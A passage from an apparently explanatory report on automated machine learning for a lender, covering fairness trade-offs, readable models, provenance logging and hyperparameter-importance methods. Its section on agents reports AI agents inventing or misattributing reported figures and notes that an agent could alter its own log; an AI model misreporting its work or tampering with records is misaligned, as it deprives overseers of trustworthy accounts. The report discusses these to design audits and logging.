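A hard constraint puts a ceiling on the gap and minimises error beneath it:

$$\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; c_1(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_2(\lambda) \le \varepsilon$$

The search returns B under a 5-point limit and C under a 3-point limit. A risk committee can understand this rule, set it before the run and check it afterwards. The limit is still a value judgement, and it can be crude. Many people would prefer a model with 83.9% accuracy and a gap of 5.1 points to B, but the 5-point limit would exclude it.

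Researchers who look to the law for a limit often cite the American four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Weerts and colleagues object that the rule belongs to a narrow area of US employment law and that turning it into a metric probably invalidates it. Also, because the rule uses the ratio between rates, a 12-point gap passes if the approval rates are 80% and 68% but fails if they are 40% and 28%.

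A model that meets a limit on validation data may still exceed it on new applicants. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, point out that ordinary tuning doesn't account for the uncertainty in its own measurements. Their approach keeps only the settings for which there is strong evidence that the true risk is below the limit. Suppose the lender will tolerate a 10% error rate, and a candidate misclassifies 90 of 1,000 loans that played no part in the search. The measured rate is 9%, but the true rate could plausibly be 10.5%, so the candidate fails. A candidate that misclassifies 80 passes, because its plausible worst case is about 9.4%. Each candidate needs stronger evidence when the lender tests many at once. Because the test is cautious, the lender will sometimes reject a model whose true error rate is within the limit. Farzaneh and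 Simeone apply the method to settings that people can adjust after training, such as the score above which the lender approves a loan.

The remaining option is to delay the choice. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains every configuration that no other dominates:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{\lambda \in \Lambda : \text{no } \lambda' \in \Lambda \text{ dominates } \lambda\}$$

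The scores of these configurations form the Pareto front. A, B and C are all on it. A model with 82% accuracy and a 6-point gap would not be, since B is better on both measures. The system returns the whole front, and a person chooses a configuration from it.

One way to trace a front is to repeat the weighted sum with many weights. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for a model pretrained to make predictions from tables, using weights from 0.1 to 25. But Karl and colleagues note that weighted sums can miss parts of the front. If the example also included a model D with 82% accuracy and a 4-point gap, no other model would dominate D, and it would be selected under a 4-point limit on the gap. But D beats C only when the weight is below 0.5 and beats B only when the weight is above 1, so D is not selected at any weight.

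Weerts and colleagues favour the front, because people often work out what they want by seeing what is available. If its policy changes, the lender can also pick another model from the front instead of starting a new search. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) adds that the front includes partly fair solutions that a constraint would exclude.

But picking from a front means setting the standard after seeing the results, which weakens accountability. The lender could reduce this risk by setting outer limits and writing down its priorities before the run, then choosing only among the models within those limits. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) follows a similar procedure. It tries a grid of weights, keeps the undominated configurations, discards those whose error is too high, and tests the chosen model once on held-out data.

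People may also struggle to interpret a front, especially one with more than two aims. *FairRF* (2026) searches for models that are both fair and effective. It outperformed many of the 26 alternatives it was compared with, but it leaves the task of helping stakeholders understand the resulting options to future work.

### Can fairness be automated?

The approval gap in the example measures demographic parity, one of many fairness criteria, which requires equal approval rates across groups. Equalised odds instead requires equal error rates, so that borrowers who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group, and so do borrowers who would default. The two criteria can conflict. If 95% of one group and 85% of the other would repay, a perfect model approves exactly those people. It satisfies equalised odds, but its 10-point approval gap exceeds the lender's 5-point limit.

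Whether the lender should enforce the limit anyway depends on why the repayment rates differ. Perhaps the lender used to charge the second group higher interest, which made repayment harder. The loan records would show the defaults but might not show why they happened. Weerts and colleagues conclude from problems like this that "fairness cannot be automated".

They still think software can choose algorithms and hyperparameters, apply techniques that reduce disparities, evaluate the results correctly, show the trade-offs, and warn when a group is too small for a reliable estimate. They also cite experiments in which tuning ordinary algorithms under a fairness limit did at least as well as using algorithms designed to be fair.

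People have to decide which groups are at risk, what counts as fair treatment of them, whether the data can be trusted and whether to build the model at all. They also decide what happens after a prediction. Weerts and colleagues give the example of courts that jail defendants a model rates as likely to reoffend. Sending those defendants to a community programme instead might reduce the harm from false alarms more than any change to the model. Similarly, a lender could offer a smaller loan or a second review to applicants its model rejects.

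A search can also satisfy a fairness metric in ways that help nobody. In lending, for example, it can close the gap between groups by refusing more good borrowers in the favoured group, or by approving the applicants in the other group who are least likely to repay and who then default. A model that approves everyone has no gap. Simões and Correia guarded against the opposite case, a model that never predicts the positive outcome, by rewarding models for finding positive cases. Weerts and colleagues think that extreme cases will rarely reach the Pareto front but that subtler ones are hard to detect. Agents may find other ways to exploit a badly specified metric.

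Optimising and judging are harder to separate in practice. Simões and Correia averaged three fairness measures to avoid relying on one, but weighting them equally is also a judgement, and they found that improving one measure sometimes worsened another. Weerts and colleagues complain that researchers typically test fairness-aware AutoML on only one to four datasets, stripped of their social context, and Simões and Correia's evidence has the same limits. It shows that a fairness objective affects the search, but it does not show that applicants get fairer treatment.

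### What practitioners cannot tell their tools

All this assumes that the system lets the operator state these preferences. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, collect several user studies in which practitioners said their tools did not. In one, users rated customisability among the worst qualities of current AutoML tools. Two others found that tuning tools optimised only predictive performance, while practitioners also had other aims, such as understanding the model. In another, users wanted to adjust the search space using what they had learned from earlier runs. Some of Sun and colleagues' interviewees worked around these limits by building their domain knowledge into the objective, which takes technical skill that many AutoML customers lack.

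Only some newer products let users explore trade-offs between fairness and performance. *Designing for Ethical AI* found that two commercial platforms, Dataiku and DataRobot, did so, while H2O and RapidMiner offered little support and AutoGluon offered none. A lender that uses one of the more limited products may have to run the search several times and compare the results itself.

Lindauer and colleagues suggest letting users compare outcomes instead of writing formulas. A credit manager who can't name a weight may still prefer B to A, and the system can infer a preference from a series of such choices. This makes the judgement easier to express, but the lender would still have to justify it to a forum.

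### Restricting the search to readable models

The lender can also require a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. The main reason, according to Billa and colleagues, is that an explanation produced after training only approximates a complex model and may misrepresent how it reached a decision, whereas a readable model is its own explanation. Restricting the search space to readable models also guarantees before the run that the result will be readable, which no weight in the metric can do.

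Readable models are more varied than the word "simple" suggests. A generalised additive model, for instance, gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{debt}) + f_3(\text{years employed})$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a starting score and each $f$ converts one feature into points. A loan officer can see from the debt curve what each level of debt contributes. The lender should still limit the size of the models it allows, since nobody can follow a decision tree with thousands of branches.

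The usual objection is that accuracy will suffer. The formula above subtracts the same number of points from every applicant with a given debt, even if that debt is only dangerous for people with seasonal work. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) confirms that additive models lose performance when complicated interactions between features dominate. It also finds that they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data (data arranged like a spreadsheet), particularly when the dataset is small. Loan records are tabular, but neural networks are not the most accurate alternative for such data, because ensembles of decision trees generally outperform them.

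Weerts and colleagues also raise a fairness objection. A model that is too simple may fit the average borrower but describe some groups badly, so a lender that chooses a simpler model for readability could disadvantage the people it was most worried about.

It is hard to say in general how much accuracy a lender would lose by considering only readable models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets, 79 of them classification problems like the lender's. No method was consistently best at classification, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would perform best. They compared readable models only with one another, so their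 results don't measure how much accuracy is lost by excluding other models. However, they cite a study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability.

Woźnica and colleagues study the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose scores fall within a chosen distance of the best. AutoML systems often find many such models but return only one. If several are nearly tied, the lender may be able to choose a readable one with little loss in score. But the near-ties that AutoGluon found were mostly ensembles of trees, so the lender can't count on finding a readable model unless it includes some in the search space.

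To measure how much accuracy it would lose by requiring a readable model for a particular set of loans, the lender can run two searches on the same data split, one with that requirement and one without. If the readable winner is half a point less accurate, the case for the black box is weak. If it is five points less accurate, the executive has to weigh accuracy against readability, and the lender should compare the two models' errors in each group of applicants before the executive decides.

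## Recording how a model was built

If the risk committee sets a 5-point limit on the approval gap, the lender may later need a dated entry in a record to prove that the limit came before the results. The lender also needs a record of the rest of the run, because the software made choices that nobody at the lender will remember.

### What an outsider should be able to do

An auditor who has never met the lender's staff should be able to open the record a year later and find out which pipelines the system tried, which it rejected and why, what each step did to the data, and who approved the choices that people made. The auditor should also be able to retrain the winning pipeline and get the same model, or one so close that the difference doesn't matter.

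This requires the history of the run as well as the plan for it. Provenance is where a dataset or model came from and what changed it. *Gypscie* (2026), which describes a system for managing models and datasets, distinguishes prospective provenance (the plan) from retrospective provenance (what ran). The lender might plan to try 200 pipelines, but 30 of them might crash.

Some departures from the plan are harder to notice than a crash. In *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026), a language model proposed changes to training programs while separate software ran and logged each trial. In some runs, the language model kept changing the batch size (the number of examples processed at a time) in the file it could edit, but the changes had no effect because the training program took its batch size from elsewhere. Anyone who read only the requested settings would think Wong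 had tested several batch sizes. The lender should therefore log the values the training program used, even if it also logs the requested ones.

### Data, code, seeds and software

To retrain a pipeline, the auditor needs the same data. The record can identify that data by its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so if the hash of today's loan file matches the one in the record, the auditor has the right file. A matching file name isn't enough, because someone may have corrected the file since. The lender also has to keep a copy of the data, because the hash can't be used to recover it. Version-control software gives each saved version of the pipeline's code a similar identifier.

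Hashes can also reveal mistakes that don't show up in scores. Wong ran 15 series of trials to test whether a memory of earlier trials helped the language model. Every series should have started from the same training file. The hashes showed that this had not happened, so Wong repeated all 15.

AutoML systems use random numbers to split the data, pick some configurations and train some models. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. The lender needs to record the seed for each use.

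The same code can also behave differently with another version of a library. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) recommends automatically capturing library versions, hardware details and container identifiers. A container packages a program with the software it depends on, so the auditor doesn't have to reinstall that software from a list. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of published biomedical notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. Of 10,388 notebooks whose listed software the researchers could install, only 1,203 ran without error and 879 reproduced the original result. The most common cause of failure was missing or unusable libraries.

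### One record for each trial

The table shows a possible record for one of the lender's 200 trials, with invented values. The codes ending in dots are shortened identifiers.

| Field | Entry | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 137 of 200 | Where this attempt came in the search |
| Pipeline | Fill in missing incomes; add repayment as a share of income; decision tree, 5 levels | What the system tried |
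| Data | Training file 9f2c…, validation file 41be… | Which loans it used |
| Changes to data | 612 missing incomes replaced with the training median; no records dropped | What the cleaning step did |
| Code and software | Code version 7d1e…, container c83a… | What to run again |
| Seeds | Split 11, search 42, training 1037 | How to repeat the random choices |
| Result | 94 errors on 1,000 validation loans | How well the model did |
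| Decision | Rejected, because trial 88 made 90 errors | Why the system discarded it |
| Looks so far | Validation 121, test 0 | How often each dataset has produced a score |
| Output | Model file e5b7… | Which model came out |
| Approvals | Metric: executive, 2 March; search space: run lead, 3 March | Who answers for the rules |

Standard tools may not fill in the row on changes to data. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) points out that popular trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases record versions and hyperparameters but were not built to record preprocessing steps or feature choices. This omission could be serious for the lender, because most of those 612 incomes might belong to self-employed borrowers. The lender may have to write its own code to count the records that each step alters in each group of applicants.

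The validation set has produced 121 scores by trial 137 because 16 trials crashed before scoring. The number of looks matters most for the test set, which gives a fair estimate only if staff don't use it to choose between models. To count looks reliably, the lender can keep the true outcomes behind a small program that accepts predictions, returns a score and adds one to a counter. The counter should carry over from one run to the next. It can't count looks by people or agents who can open the outcomes file directly.

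Crashed trials need records as well. Wong's software writes a note before each trial starts and removes it only after logging the outcome, so a note left behind by a crash prompts someone to account for that trial. Wong also ran a version that logged only successful trials, and it left no record of 43 trials out of 50. The missing trials were the ones that failed, and their proportion means little because Wong chose the tasks to cover a range of failure rates. But on one task all 30 trials failed, and the empty log looked the same as if nobody had run anything. A log that is missing only some trials can mislead too. If every pipeline that kept incomplete loan records crashed, the lender would have searched a much narrower range than a reader would expect from "200 pipelines".

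The lender also has to stop people from secretly rewriting the log. In an append-only log, software can add entries but not change old ones. A hash chain makes changes detectable because each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering entry 137 breaks its link to entry 138. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the lender should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider.

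An append-only log protects old entries only from software that follows the append-only rule. When Wong repeated the 15 faulty series, the scripts deleted the old logs because they worked outside the logging software. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that descriptions of the main tracing systems reported no protection against tampering, so readers of those logs have to trust whoever holds them.

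### Linking a model to its data

The auditor can answer more questions if the lender links its records into a graph. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides the vocabulary. Its entities are things such as files and models, its activities are steps such as cleaning and training, and its agents are the people, organisations or software responsible for a step. The links record which entities an activity used and which it generated. For trial 137, the main path is:

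loan file → cleaning → training data → training → model e5b7… → scoring → 94 errors

The auditor can trace the model back to the loans it was trained on. If the lender discovers that 300 loans were in the wrong currency, it can also trace those loans forward to every model trained on them.

*yProv4ML* (2025) introduces a tool that collects this information during training and saves it in the standard PROV format. But even a complete provenance graph doesn't guarantee that someone can repeat the run. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes the same tool and notes that reruns without extra work are still a goal.

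### Model cards, datasheets and audit trails

Earlier documentation used standard forms. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, summarise a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Datasheets describe how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls such documents snapshots because they describe a model or dataset at one moment. A card for the lender's model would give its error rate but would not normally list the 199 rejected pipelines or name the person who accepted the winner.

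Tracking tools capture more of the technical history but often leave out who approved a change and why. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that records technical events and human decisions in one time-stamped sequence. In their example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators would need to know which version was running, how staff had configured it, who had approved it and whether anyone had made emergency fixes. In many organisations, this information is scattered across trackers, configuration files and emails.

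The proposed trail also records waivers, which are decisions to set a rule aside. If the lender's committee accepts a model with a 5.1-point approval gap when the limit is 5 points, the entry should give the reason, the approver's name and how long the exception lasts.

### Documents that software writes

Software can now produce much of this documentation. Ordinary programs copy settings and scores from the log, and language models draft descriptions. Two tests from 2026 measured how well language models write model cards.

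*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) reports on cards generated for 48 popular models from their files and papers. Twenty-six cards were entirely correct, and the other 22 had one to three incorrect sections each. In 60% of the errors, the card did not match the source it cited, for instance on the size of a dataset. About 23% were claims that the source didn't support. Some errors arose because the sources disagreed. For one version of the speech-recognition model Whisper, the paper gives 80 audio channels and the configuration file gives 128. These figures are approximate because a panel of language models judged the cards, and Toma and colleagues did not check its verdicts by hand.

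Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, measured what generated cards leave out, using 2,541 models and datasets. The best of the ten language models they tested stuck closely to its sources but omitted 21% of the fields in the reference model cards. Giving it more source documents hardly helped. On average, the ten models filled in over 70% of explicit details such as architecture, but fewer than half of the fields on subjects like ethics and maintenance. The best model dates from 2025, so newer ones may omit less. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to review.

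Both tests covered published models, and Toma and colleagues found that the accompanying paper was the most useful source. The lender's model has no paper, but it has a structured log. Ordinary software can copy the numbers from that log, so a language model doesn't need to interpret it. People should write the sections that require judgement, such as what the model is for and when staff should not use it. The law may also require particular documents.

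### Extra records for agents

In search-based AutoML, the configuration describes a pipeline almost completely. But a model-building agent writes new code as it works, so the lender has to save every version of the code the agent runs, along with the output and any intermediate files. The lender also needs the prompts, the exact version of the language model, and the inputs and result of every tool call. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the PROV graph to cover these items, so an auditor can trace a file back to the tool that created it, and from there to the language model's response.

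The lender should also save the agent's stated reasons, but should not treat them as proof of why it acted. Wang and colleagues class such reasons as "declared", the weakest kind of evidence in their scheme, because a language model can cite a document it didn't use or act on information it never mentions. Suppose the agent writes that it dropped postcodes because they did not improve the validation score. The reviewer can confirm from the code that it dropped them and from the log that it compared scores with and without them, but can't confirm from either that this comparison was the reason.

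Reviewers also need to check the figures in an agent's report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that removed half the connections in a small neural network and reported that the pruned network would use about 596 picojoules of energy. The agent's results file gave 1,191.4 picojoules, the same as for the full network. The agent had halved that number to get the lower figure, which no code had produced.

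Such mismatches are common in research papers written by agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) classified results as fabricated in 26% of papers by Claude Code, 41% by Codex and 82% by Kimi Code. This broad category includes false references and settings that differ from the code. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and invented numbers were less common.

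Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor check. In the data from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, it accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. The lender can instead require the agent to attach a trial identifier to every number in its report, so software can look up the right entry. Reporting on one loan model is simpler than writing a research paper, so errors may be less frequent.

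*Beyond the Text* (2026) separates mismatches that a reviewer can find by reading the code from those that appear only when someone runs it. For example, a careful reader would notice if an agent's program defined a fairness adjustment but never used it. The reviewer would have to run the program to find out if it performed far worse than the agent reported. The lender should both read and run the code for the winning model.

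The agent should not write the log itself. In K-Dense BYOK, a research assistant that Brueckner and colleagues built at their company, the application logs each of the agent's actions, with hashes of the files involved. When the agent runs a command whose effects the application can't observe directly, the application compares the folder before and after. It labels each link between an action and a file as observed, as inferred if a neighbouring action could have caused the change, or as declared if the agent's own report is the only evidence. The log doesn't yet capture the software environment. The agent has no tool for writing to the log, but it could still alter the log by running commands, because the file is in the project folder. An operator using a similar design should therefore send a copy of the log to a computer that the agent can't reach. Even a sound log helps only if reviewers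 can spot problems in it, and whether they can needs separate testing.

### Why a rerun may give a different result

An auditor can repeat the whole search or only retrain the selected pipeline. Retraining is much easier and is enough to confirm that the recorded pipeline produces the model the lender released. Repeating the search also tests how the system arrived at that pipeline, but the result can differ for several reasons.

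A time limit can make the search hard to repeat, so a limit on the number of pipelines is better if the lender can use one. If the lender needs a time limit, the auditor can work through the logged list of pipelines without repeating the search that chose them.

When trials run in parallel, the search can take another path if trial 41 finishes before trial 40, because the system picks each new pipeline using the results so far. Graphics processors may also add numbers in a varying order, which affects rounding. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last decimal place. The lender should log the order in which trials finish and turn on any setting that makes training repeatable. It should also agree beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, such as two more or fewer errors per 1,000 loans.

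Wong notes that a provider can replace the hosted language model an agent uses without changing the model's name, and the same prompt may then produce different code. The best remedy is to save the code and rerun it. To repeat the agent's work too, the lender would need a language model it can store and run itself, which may be less capable.

Before release, the lender can ask someone outside the team, or a fresh agent, to retrain the winning model using only the record. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested coding agents on a published social science study. When the agents persistently failed to match the published values, the main cause appeared to be gaps in the documentation, not a lack of ability. If the lender's retraining fails, it could reveal a missing field while the people who can fill it in still remember what belongs there.

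### Trade secrets, personal data and unread logs

A vendor that refuses to reveal its search method can still give the lender a hash of the confidential log after each run and agree by contract to show the full log to an independent auditor. The auditor can use the hash to check that the vendor has not edited the log since. If the vendor hands over the winning pipeline, the lender can retrain it without knowing how the search found it.

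Logs can also expose personal data. An agent that prints a few rows of a table to inspect them may copy applicants' names and incomes into an append-only log, where they are hard to remove. The lender should keep loan data in a separate store with restricted access, refer to files by hash, and filter personal details out of tool results before logging them. It can then delete loan records without damaging the log, though nobody will be able to retrain exactly the same model. These measures solve only part of the problem, and Wang and colleagues list privacy-preserving auditing as one of the field's open problems.

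The volume of records is also a problem. The 200 trials alone produce 2,200 entries if each trial has the eleven fields in the table, and an agent's tool calls can add far more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. The lender should decide in advance which actions are high-risk, such as reading test loans or changing the scoring code, because an action's importance may not be obvious when it happens.

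Readers who are not data scientists also need a summary. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) observe that decision-makers want to know, for example, whether they can trust the data. The lender could give its risk committee a page or two that answers the committee's questions and links each answer to the relevant entries.

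It is still uncertain whether detailed logs improve human audits. Wong did not test this, but suggests planting errors and measuring whether reviewers with the logs find the errors faster. The lender could try the same with its own reviewer, using a copy of an old run.

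## Explaining the search and the chosen model

An auditor can use a complete log to establish that trial 88 beat the other 199, but not to explain why. The lender's reviewer might want to know which settings made trial 88 better, whether the search missed something, or why the model refused a particular applicant. These questions need different methods, and the methods that explain a search can mislead anyone who doesn't know how the search collected its data.

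### Four levels of explanation

Lindauer and colleagues sort such questions into four levels. The first and most familiar level concerns the final model, such as which features lead it to refuse an applicant. The second concerns the learning algorithm. A data scientist might ask whether performance had levelled off or would have kept improving with more training. The third concerns the AutoML system on this task, including why it chose this pipeline and how the hyperparameters affected the result. The fourth and widest level concerns the AutoML system across many tasks, such as whether a different search method would suit small datasets better.

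Lindauer and colleagues expect domain experts, such as the lender's credit manager, to care most about the final model. Data scientists also want to know why the system returned it. Machine-learning researchers are often more interested in how sensitive the result is to each hyperparameter, and AutoML researchers study the system itself.

A study by Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2023), *XAutoML*, partly supports this. They asked 36 people (domain experts, data scientists and AutoML researchers) to rank 24 kinds of information by how much each would help them trust AutoML. Nearly everyone put the model's performance first, followed by explanations of its behaviour. Domain experts cared less than the others about the structure of pipelines, and AutoML researchers cared more about how the search worked. But the groups differed significantly on only eight of the items. For the rest, preferences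 depended on a person's own background, so the lender should ask its reviewer what they need instead of guessing from their job title.

Explanations that span many tasks can help vendors design better searches, though a lender will rarely need them. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) uses records of more than nine million pipelines to identify which hyperparameters are worth tuning on a new task. Searches that used this guidance were faster than an ordinary search and found more accurate models. *Explaining AutoClustering* (2026) does similar work for systems that sort unlabelled data into groups. Many methods for explaining a search don't work for this problem because there are no correct answers to score a pipeline against.

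### The case for human-centred AutoML

The four levels are part of a wider argument by Lindauer and colleagues that AutoML researchers have concentrated on accuracy and speed and neglected transparency, flexibility and ease of use. They trace most of the field's remaining problems to designers paying too little attention to how people work with these systems.

A typical system runs once and returns one model, but people often discover what they want only when they see a result. The credit manager might notice that the winning model relies on data from a form the lender is about to abolish, which nobody had thought to rule out. Lindauer and colleagues therefore want systems that people can question and redirect, with software doing the repetitive tuning and people supplying knowledge of the problem. An expert may also recognise that a score is too good to be true, perhaps because the data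 include something the lender learns only after making the loan. Lindauer and colleagues argue that without explanations, automation can leave people dependent on a system they do not understand.

One objection to involving people is that it takes up the time AutoML was supposed to save. Lindauer and colleagues acknowledge that it takes time, but expect combining people with AutoML to be no more expensive overall. That may be true for a company with data scientists, but it is harder to believe for one that bought AutoML because it had none.

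They also predict that AutoML without closer human involvement will reach a lower ceiling in performance, ethics and safety. The prediction about performance has held up poorly since 2024, because agents working alone now beat most human entrants in some prediction contests. But a contest supplies the problem, the data and the metric. The lender has to decide on those itself, so the argument for involving people is much stronger in its case.

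### Three ways to explain a search

Suppose the lender's search varied only two settings of a model built from many small decision trees. One is the depth of the trees, and the other is the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The four combinations have these accuracies on the validation loans.

| | Shallow trees | Deeper trees |
|---|---|---|
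| Low learning rate | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| High learning rate | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Ablation explains the winning configuration by comparing it with a default. If the default is a low learning rate with shallow trees, the lender gained 0.16 by searching. The data scientist switches settings from the default to the winner one at a time. Switching the learning rate first adds 0.10, and then switching the depth adds 0.06. In the opposite order, the depth adds only 0.02 and the learning rate adds 0.14. Both accounts are correct, so there is no single answer to how much each setting contributed.

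Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSHAP*, avoid the problem by considering every subset of the settings:

$$\nu(S) = \mathrm{Val}(\lambda^{*} \oplus_S \lambda^{0})$$

Here $\lambda^{0}$ is the default, $\lambda^{*}$ is the winner, and $\nu(S)$ is the validation score when the settings in $S$ take the winner's values and the others keep their defaults. They then calculate each setting's Shapley value, which comes from a game theory rule for dividing a joint gain. It is the setting's average contribution over all possible orders, so the learning rate gets (0.10 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.12 and the depth gets (0.02 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.04, which add up to the full 0.16. This takes far more computation than switching the settings in one order, because ten settings have 1,024 subsets, while a single order needs at most 11 configurations. The result also depends on the default, so a report should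 name the default it used.

A partial-dependence curve shows how the score changes with one setting, averaged over all the others. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, define it as

$$c_S(\lambda_S) = \mathbb{E}_{\lambda_C}\left[c(\lambda_S, \lambda_C)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{m}\left(\lambda_S, \lambda_C^{(i)}\right)$$

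where $\lambda_S$ is the setting of interest, $\lambda_C$ stands for all the others and $c$ is the measured result. Measuring every combination would take too long, so the right-hand side uses $\hat{m}$, the prediction of the search's own statistical model, known as a surrogate. In the example, raising the learning rate lifts average accuracy from 0.71 to 0.83, and deepening the trees lifts it from 0.75 to 0.79.

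Functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, measures how much of the variation in scores is due to each setting. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, split the surrogate's predictions into parts:

$$\hat{m}(\lambda) = \sum_{U} f_U(\lambda_U), \qquad f_U(\lambda_U) = a_U(\lambda_U) - \sum_{W \subsetneq U} f_W(\lambda_W)$$

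$U$ runs over all subsets of the settings, including the empty one, and $a_U$ is the average prediction when the settings in $U$ are fixed. The effect of a group of settings is whatever its smaller subsets don't explain. The importance of $U$ is its share of the variance, $F_U = V_U / V$, where $V_U$ is the average of $f_U^2$ and $V$ is the total variance.

The overall average in the example is 0.77. A low learning rate averages 0.71 and a high one 0.83, so the effect of the learning rate is −0.06 or +0.06, and its variance is 0.06² = 0.0036. The effect of depth is −0.02 or +0.02, with a variance of 0.0004. Adding these effects to the average predicts 0.85 for the best cell, but its accuracy is 0.86. The extra 0.01 is the interaction, which arises because deeper trees help more when the learning rate is high. The predictions for all four cells are off by 0.01, which gives the interaction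 a variance of 0.0001. The three variances add up to 0.0041, so the learning rate accounts for about 88% of the variance, depth for 10% and their interaction for 2%.

By the Shapley calculation, the learning rate was responsible for only 75% of the gain. The two figures measure different things, and the other one squares the effects, which gives large ones more weight. Neither shows whether to raise or lower a setting, so it is sensible to include a partial-dependence curve, which does.

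### What importance scores depend on

Hutter and colleagues developed a fast, exact way to calculate these shares when the surrogate is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They found that a few hyperparameters usually account for most of the variation, even when there are hundreds. But *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (2026) found no small group that users could tune while safely leaving the rest at their defaults.

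A setting's importance also varies with the data and the goal. *Hyperparameter Importance for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that tree depth should matter a lot when features interact and hardly at all when their effects simply add up. *Leveraging AutoML for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2026) calculates importance separately for prediction error and carbon emissions. The lender could do the same for its error rate and its approval gap, because a setting that barely affects one might strongly affect the other.

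A less obvious influence is the range of values the search may try. In an example from Wever and colleagues, two settings each add one point to the score when they take their best value. Suppose one has two possible values and the other has ten. If every value is equally likely, functional ANOVA attributes 74% of the variance to the first setting and only 26% to the second, although both contribute equally to the best score. Wever and colleagues propose measuring the best score that someone could reach by tuning only the settings in $S$:

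$$\nu(S) = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \mathrm{Val}(\lambda \oplus_S \lambda^{0})$$

Starting from a default where neither setting has its best value, this treats the two as equal.

Settings that exist only for certain algorithms, such as tree depth, are also hard to score for importance. Optuna, a widely used tuning library, leaves them out of its importance scores by default. Other tools fill in a made-up value. Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe (2026), in *Conditional PED-ANOVA*, tested the usual workarounds on an artificial problem in which one setting was switched off in every good configuration. Several workarounds gave that setting as high a score as the one that mattered. Their own method measures a setting's effect only among trials where it was active and attributes differences between algorithms to the choice of algorithm.

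The same experiment shows that importance depends on how good a result the user wants. Choosing the right branch of the search space was enough to reach the better half of the results. To reach the top tenth, users also had to tune a setting within that branch. A chart for the lender should therefore be labeled as covering either all 200 pipelines or only the best ones.

### Why data from a search can mislead

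A data scientist could skip the surrogate and average the scores in the log. *A Reproducible Log-Driven AutoML Framework for Interpretable Pipeline Optimization* (2026) does this for models that predict health risks. It averages the scores for each option at a pipeline step and rates the step by how much those averages vary. This is easy to check, but it assumes the search compared the options fairly. If the search tried dropping incomplete loan records mostly with weak algorithms, that option will look worse than it is.

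Searches sample unevenly by design, because they spend most of their trials where results look promising. A surrogate trained on those trials is accurate in well-explored regions and unreliable elsewhere, but a partial-dependence curve gives every region equal weight.

Suppose 180 of the lender's 200 trials used a high learning rate. With only 20 trials at the low rate, the surrogate might predict an accuracy of 0.62 for deeper trees at that rate, when the true figure is 0.72. The average for deeper trees would then be (0.62 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.74, slightly below the 0.75 for shallow trees. The curve would show deeper trees reducing accuracy, even though they improve it at both learning rates.

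Moosbauer and colleagues found a mistake of this kind when tuning a neural network on the public "shuttle" dataset. The estimated curve suggested that allowing more units in the network increased its error, but the reference curve, based on 2,000 randomly chosen configurations, showed the opposite.

They propose two remedies. One is to draw a confidence band around the curve, using the surrogate's own uncertainty $\hat{s}^2$:

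$$\hat{s}^2_S(\lambda_S) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{s}^2\left(\lambda_S, \lambda_C^{(i)}\right)$$

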